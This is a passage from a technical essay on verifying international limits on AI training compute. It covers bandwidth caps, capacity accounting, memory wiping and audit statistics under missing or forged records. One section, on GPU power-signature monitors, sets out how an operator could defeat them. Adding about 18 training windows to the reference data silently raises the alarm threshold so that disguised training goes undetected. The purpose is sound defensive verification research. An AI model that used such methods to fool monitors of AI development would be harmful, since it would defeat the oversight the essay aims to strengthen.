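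Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting communication between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry prompts and answers, but not the results that chips exchange during a large training run. Any training would therefore have to fit within the group, and at the speed assumed earlier, 128 chips would need about 62 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

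Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of one megabyte a second therefore separated all the inference they tested from ordinary training.

They also tried a published training method that exchanges results between servers only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, and the monitor flagged them. This was only one test of a basic version, and later methods may need less communication.

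The gap should be even wider for a large model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, would require each copy of the model to send 1.34 terabytes per step. At one megabyte a second, that would take more than 15 days. However, they estimate that 72 modern chips serving the model would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, so a real limit would have to depend on the number of chips in each group.

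The prototype ran on the operator's own machines, where the operator could easily falsify the readings, and it took a reading only every 15 seconds. A usable version would need hardware that the verifier trusts. Amodo Design has built a prototype that applies limits with separate network processors. The limit would also need an exception for loading a model onto the chips, which exceeded one megabyte a second in the test. Reinforcement learning remains a problem because much of it is inference and needs little communication.

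### Accounting for unused capacity

Re-running recorded work can show that the record is accurate, but it can't rule out unrecorded work. If a site with a million chips declares work that fills 60% of its capacity, and every re-run matches, the other 40% could still complete the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation run in about a week.

A full record of the outside links would narrow this gap, because the operator would have to explain all the data that left the site. Scher and Thiergart also propose adding up the verified work, subtracting it from the site's total capacity, and showing that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The table applies this argument to the same run, which takes 2.9 million chip-days.

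| Chips at the site | Chip-days a year left if 95% is accounted for | Share the verifier must account for to rule out the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.8 million | 92.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 18 million | 99.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 183 million | 99.9% |

The accounting has to be more exact at larger sites. Accounting for 95% of capacity would be enough at the smallest site but would leave room for six such runs at the middle one.

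Counting the hours chips were busy is not exact enough. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its computing capacity, so a chip assigned to a declared job could have a lot of capacity left over. They would look for declared work that runs more slowly than necessary, uses too much power or produces unexpected physical signals. The verifier must also make sure that the operator has not exaggerated the declared work to hide other work. Baker and colleagues find such exaggeration hardest to detect when the declared code contains calculations that serve no purpose.

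*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a way to measure the declared work directly. The verifier re-runs a sample of requests, measures how much computing or memory they need, scales the result up to the full load, and compares it with the capacity of the servers. The essay sets a target of accounting for more than 95% of that capacity. It assumes that an operator might already have about 5% of its computing power in secret data centers, so hiding less than that at declared sites would add little.

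A verifier can also account for idle chips by checking their memory. As in the test by Monfared and colleagues, the verifier fills the memory with random data, but then simply asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A server that has replaced those pieces with a hidden model cannot return them in time.

The data would have to fill almost all of the memory to leave no room for a hidden model. In the essay's example of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each, a one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of the total. By the formula for re-running segments, the verifier would need to request about 57,500 random pieces to have a 95% chance of finding a gap of that size. The verifier would also need to know exactly how much memory the server has, including any that the chip's built-in software reserves.

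Filling the memory also erases whatever was there before. The essay suggests doing this every few minutes so that a hidden model could not remain on the server for long. But Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole block would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks hours. On those figures, wiping memory every few minutes is impossible, though a verifier could still wipe it occasionally or on chips that the operator has declared idle.

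None of these methods is ready for use. The essay's author knew of no prototype that met its targets, but later added that some of the methods could probably be prototyped within months. Amodo Design has published a first test of memory wiping, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work.

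## How missing, altered or corrupted records change the answer

The figure of 35 random audits for a 30-day run assumes that the year's record is complete and genuine. But some windows may be missing, and the operator may have falsified others. More audits can make up for a limited number of such windows, but they do not help if a single fault or deception has made the whole record false.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) splits the chance of detection into the chance that a sample includes a defective item and the chance that the measurement detects the defect. Missing windows reduce the chance that an audit samples evidence of training, while altered windows reduce the chance that the check detects training where it took place.

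### Missing records

Suppose an agreement lets an operator lose 5% of a year's records, or 18.25 days, without consequence. If the gaps came at random, they would remove about 1.5 of the 30 training days, and the verifier would need 37 audits instead of 35. An operator who could choose the gaps would put them all in the run, leaving only 11.75 days of training on file. If an audit that lands on a gap simply finds nothing, the verifier then needs:

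n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 11.75/365) = −2.996 / −0.0327 = 91.6

This rounds up to 92 audits. Drawing a replacement for each missing window lowers the number only to 87. The table shows how the number of audits required grows with the share of the year that may be missing, assuming all the gaps fall during the training run.

| Share of the year that may be missing | Training days left on file | Random audits for a 95% chance |
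|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 35 |
| 1% | 26.4 | 40 |
| 2% | 22.7 | 47 |
| 5% | 11.8 | 92 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 1,366 |
| 8.3% | 0 | none sufficient |

Detecting shorter runs requires smaller gaps in the records. If 1% of a year's records can be missing, that allows 3.65 days of gaps, enough to hide all of the earlier 2.9-day run on a million chips.

The operator loses this advantage if every gap is grounds for investigation. An audit that lands on a missing window then exposes the operator to the same scrutiny as one that lands on training, so all 30 days count again and 35 audits are enough. The verifier can also find the gaps from the timestamps, without sampling. But the investigation must be able to establish what the chips were doing. If the verifier ends up accepting every claim of a broken meter, it needs 92 audits again.

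The rule also burdens honest operators. At a site that loses 5% of its records at random, 35 audits have an 83% chance of finding at least one gap. If the site loses only 0.1%, the chance is about 3%.

US air-pollution rules penalize gaps more gradually. Under eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (2026), a plant owner must fill each missing hour of sulfur dioxide readings with a substitute value, which gets harsher as the monitor's data become less available. If data are available at least 95% of the time, the owner can fill a gap of up to 24 hours with the average of the hours just before and after it. Between 80% and 90%, the owner must use the highest reading from the last 720 valid hours, and below 80%, the highest concentration the plant could produce.

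The mildest of these rules would work badly for an AI verifier, because an operator could do permitted work just before and after each gap. The harshest would be more useful. An agreement could count every missing chip-hour as training at full speed and add it to the operator's total. Large sites would have the least room for error, as with unused capacity. A site with a million chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations once 0.8% of its yearly chip-hours were missing.

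A second meter would make such a rule less burdensome. The emissions rules require no substitute values while a certified backup monitor is recording, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). If two meters each failed independently 5% of the time, both would be out at the same time for less than one day a year. A power cut, or an operator who disconnected both, could still create a longer gap.

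A stricter approach is to shut down the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would require operators to power off AI hardware whenever verification could not give enough assurance about its use. Inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm that it stayed off. A shutdown would limit the length of a gap in the records only if the verifier learned of the failure quickly. The IAEA's monitoring equipment can regularly send "state-of-health" data, which reveal a fault or tampering early enough for inspectors to act.

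### Separately altered records

Now suppose that nothing is missing, but the operator has replaced some of the training windows with convincing records of permitted work. Let r be the chance that a training window is genuine, independently of the others. If the check recognizes only genuine training windows, the sample size is:

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − rL/N)

This is the formula for an imperfect check with r in place of d, so the number of audits needed again grows by a factor of roughly 1/r, to 72 if r is 50% and 363 if it is 10%. If the check is also imperfect, the two rates multiply. If half of the training windows are genuine and the check works 90% of the time, the verifier needs 80 audits.

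This formula applies to changes the operator made before committing to the record, since later changes would no longer match the fingerprints. It also assumes nobody recognizes a forgery, which is the best case for the operator. If comparison with another record exposes a forged window with probability c, an audit of a window from the training run succeeds with probability r + (1 − r)c. For example, if 10% of the training windows are genuine and comparison exposes half of the forgeries, the verifier needs 65 audits instead of 363.

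### When the whole record is false

A compromised meter could make every window look permitted. If q is the chance of such a common-cause failure, the overall chance of catching the run is:

P(detection) = (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − L/N)<sup>n</sup>]

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as the number of audits grows, so the probability of detection can never exceed 1 − q. The same kind of ceiling appeared when the power tracker missed some disguised runs all day.

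| Chance that the whole record is false | Highest possible chance of detection | Random audits for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 35 |
| 1% | 99% | 38 |
| 2% | 98% | 41 |
| 4% | 96% | 54 |
| 5% | 95% | nearly the whole record |
| 10% | 90% | none sufficient |

At q = 10%, 35 audits give an 85.5% chance of detection, and further audits can raise it to at most 90%, which is short of the 95% target. A verifier should therefore spend its money on making the record more trustworthy. If better safeguards lowered q to 1%, 38 audits would meet the target. By contrast, if each training window had an independent 50% chance of being false, 72 audits would meet it without better safeguards.

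The three failures can also occur together. If g training days are missing, the formula becomes:

P(detection) = (1 − q) × [1 − (1 − r(L − g)/N)<sup>n</sup>]

Suppose that 2% of the year is missing, all of it during the run, that 90% of the remaining training windows are genuine, and that q is 2%. The verifier then needs 61 audits. A 95% target can therefore still be met with moderate damage of all three kinds, provided that q stays below 5%.

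Unlike the number of missing windows, q depends on the verifier's judgment. There appears to be no published estimate for AI data centers, and the value would depend on the operator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues against calling a device simply "tamper-proof" and instead rates protections against different classes of adversary. It predicts that companies trying to avoid reporting rules would mostly use software attacks, which existing techniques such as signed firmware could in principle prevent. A government with physical control of the equipment could do more, so a q based on experience with companies may be too low for an international agreement.

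Nuclear inspectors also distinguish between random and systematic measurement error. According to the IAEA's glossary, repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error, which stays the same throughout the series. Inspectors can estimate a systematic error by measuring an object whose true value they know. A verifier can likewise test a monitor with a known sample of training, although an experiment on a real chip shows that this test can miss a serious failure.

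### Comparing a chip with its declared work

The classifiers described earlier learn what training looks like. A verifier could instead record a chip doing the work its operator has declared, and later flag anything that differs from those recordings. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson tests this method, called a signature check. It needs no examples of prohibited work, and it is harder to evade because hidden training has to resemble the specific work the operator declared. But it relies on an additional set of records, the reference recordings, and if these are wrong, every later judgment may be wrong too.

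Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one Nvidia H200, using a probe clamped to a supply cable. In the declared runs, the chip processed prompts or generated answers with a small language model, or sat idle. Other runs disguised training in five ways, including alternating it with declared inference and running the two at the same time.

The software scores each five-second window with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the example windows at random. An unusual window is isolated after only a few splits, so it receives a high score. Kimpson built the forest only from declared work, then scored 340 other windows of declared work and set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of them exceeded.

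With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows under every disguise. At that rate, detecting the 30-day run still takes 35 random audits. On a separate test day, the check flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the model was generating answers and 0.1% of the idle windows.

Kimpson also ran the check as a continuous monitor over the test day, judging a new window every second. An alarm started when the check flagged three out of five consecutive windows. The day's inference contained 192 hidden episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor detected the other 188. In 47 cases, an earlier alarm was still on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected but left them out of the median delay, which was 3.0 seconds. All the episodes alternated training with inference, so the test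 did not cover training that runs at the same time as inference.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a single chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, though one alarm is a weak basis for an estimate. The chip was idle for most of those hours and generated answers for only about 28 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28 minutes, but that is still consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour.

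An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation.

### Visible and silent failures

Kimpson then deliberately damaged the reference. Some damage caused constant alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would notice the problem. Other damage stopped the monitor from detecting training without causing any alarms on permitted work. The table shows the results when parts of the declared work were missing from the reference.

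| Work used to build the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, idle | Answers, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Answers | Answers | All side-by-side windows flagged | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Answers | Answers, idle | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |

In the second row, idle periods are missing from the whole reference. The monitor flags them as suspicious and raises an alarm almost continuously, so the failure is visible. The omission could be an honest mistake, for example if inspectors recorded only one of the operator's declared workloads.

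The third row shows a more dangerous case. The forest's training data contains no idle windows, so the forest gives them very high scores, but they make up half of the threshold set. The threshold has to rise from 0.569 to 0.786 to accept most of them, and hidden training then scores below it. The higher threshold also hides a second mistake, which is that prompt reading is missing from the forest's training data too. The monitor in the second row would flag all prompt reading, while the one in the third row flags none.

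An operator could cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. Kimpson tested this by adding windows of undisguised training to the threshold set. Adding 18 windows to the original 340 lowered detection of one hidden run from 100% to zero. The added windows amounted to 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recording. The hidden run trained alongside declared inference and was the one that most resembled the declared work.

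The number 18 comes from Kimpson's threshold, which allows 5% of the reference windows to score above it. The enlarged set has 358 windows, and 5% of 358 is 17.9. The 18 training windows have the highest scores and use up this allowance, so the threshold rises to where the training scores begin. Honest work then causes fewer alarms than before, and the verifier gets no warning.

A stricter limit on false alarms makes this kind of corruption easier. If only 1% of the reference windows score above the threshold, adding four windows to the reference is enough to hide the run; at 10%, it takes 38 windows. A verifier who lowers the false-alarm rate therefore has to guard the reference more carefully.

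If the other part of the reference, which is used to build the forest, includes training, the forest may classify training as normal. When Kimpson added 50 training windows to the original 680, the check flagged no windows from a separate run that updated all of the model's weights. It still flagged every window from a run that used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Detection of the hidden run fell to zero only when training made up about 60% of the forest's examples.

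### Why a known sample of training may not reveal the problem

A verifier can test a monitor by giving it work known to be training. A working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the monitor in the third row of the table flagged only 0.17%, so a single test run would expose that silent failure.

The same test does not expose the damage from the 18 added windows. With those windows in the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training but none of the hidden run. Ordinary training differs strongly from the declared work, so most of it still scores above the raised threshold. The hidden run mixes training with declared inference, so it scores lower and falls below the threshold. The verifier would see the monitor pass the test and might wrongly conclude that it could also catch disguised training.

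Kimpson therefore recommends test samples that resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden training would. The signature check lets the monitor run without examples of disguised training, but the verifier still needs some to test whether the monitor works. An operator could still use a disguise that resembles the declared work more closely than any of the verifier's samples.

The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen. Kimpson calls the corruption tests exploratory and took the added training from existing runs. A hostile operator could choose more effective training to add, though a careful verifier might notice.

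### Cleaning or replacing the reference

Statistical theory helps explain why corruption can make a monitor quieter. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study tests that compare a new item with a set of supposedly normal ones. Suppose the set contains m normal items and k abnormal ones, and the test is meant to have a false-alarm rate of α. They prove that:

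Actual false-alarm rate ≤ α − k/(m + 1) × (1 − α − F)

F is the average share of the abnormal items that score no higher than the threshold. With 340 clean windows, 18 training windows and α at 5%, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.6% if all the training windows score higher than declared work. The paper's rule would set the threshold at the second-lowest training score, so F is 2/18. In experiments on nine datasets, Bashari and colleagues likewise found that contamination made the tests too cautious.

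One proposal is to check the highest-scoring items in the reference, for example the top 50, and remove only those that turn out to be abnormal. Deleting high scores without checking them would also remove legitimate items and cause too many false alarms. In Kimpson's example, the top 50 of the 358 windows would include all 18 training windows if those had the highest scores. The verifier would still need another record, such as network traffic, to find out what the chip was doing in each window.

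This method is meant for accidental contamination. An operator might add training to the reference that does not score highly. The method also does not repair a forest that has already learned to treat training as normal. It is safer to record the reference while the operator cannot train. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, but does not test a way to rule out training during it. Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware instead. The operator could not corrupt those recordings, but they might not match the operator's chips closely enough.

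One supervised session would probably not be enough. Kimpson built a small reference from about four minutes of a single run, and it flagged 29% of the same kind of permitted work from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of that run. The verifier would need to supervise several sessions on different days and repeat the process when the operator declared new work.

### Which safeguard addresses which failure

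The table compares four safeguards. None of them covers every failure alone.

| Safeguard | Missing windows | Altered windows | Whole record false | Corrupted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meter owned by the verifier | Operator cannot simply switch off logging | Operator cannot edit the readings | Helps if the meter is sound and covers all the power | No protection |
| Tamper evidence | Can show whether someone interfered | Can reveal interference | Can reveal interference with the meter | Protects recordings only after they are made |
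| Independent records | A second record can fill the gap | Records may disagree | Records may disagree, unless both are false | Can show what ran during the recording |
| Physical inspection of sampled equipment | Can find disconnected meters | Can find altered devices | Can find widespread tampering | Inspectors can supervise the recording |

In their work on energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot forge the meter's readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers obtain external devices through supply chains they trust, while operators limit what the devices can transmit. A signature check can still fail when the meter is trustworthy. In Kimpson's corruption tests, the probe measured the current correctly, but the check failed because the reference contained training activity.

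Tamper evidence lets a verifier treat an altered record much like a missing one. The IAEA uses electronic seals that log each opening and closing, and simpler seals with unique markings. Inspectors must examine the seal, how it is attached, and the enclosure. If someone has compromised a security-critical part of a device, the agency cannot authenticate its data or use them as independent evidence. Similarly, a broken seal on a data-center meter would give the verifier reason to distrust the readings, but the true ones could not be recovered from the seal, so the agreement would still need a rule for missing records.

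*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection. Tamper evidence for AI chips is less advanced. Scher and Thiergart think checking chips for tampering would be easy if the chips already had good tamper-evident features.

Independent records can reduce q. If two records each have a 10% chance of being false and fail independently, both are false only 1% of the time. The highest possible chance of detection then rises from 90% to 99%, if the verifier investigates every disagreement and can determine which record is wrong. Similarly, the IAEA normally applies two containment or surveillance measures where nuclear material is difficult to verify.

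A power meter and a network tap are a promising pair because they measure different things. Cankaya and colleagues propose a tap whose data both sides could trust. But one supplier or maintenance team might be able to compromise both devices. If such a shared cause accounted for 2 percentage points of each record's 10% chance of being false, both records would be false about 2.7% of the time, and the ceiling would be 97.3%. Two meters of the same model on the same cable would probably share even more of their risk.

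Inspectors can also compare the equipment with the records. Scher and Thiergart suggest counting the chips and comparing the power they should draw with the power actually drawn, mainly to find undeclared chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes checking a random sample of chips for tampering, much as Shavit does. Avellar and Grunewald class on-site inspection as an established but invasive method.

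Inspecting a random sample of meters works well only if many of them have been tampered with. At a site with 1,000 meters, of which 50 are compromised, inspecting about 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one compromised meter. If only one is compromised, inspectors must check 950 for the same chance. When the audits depend on a single meter for the whole building, inspectors should examine that meter on every visit.
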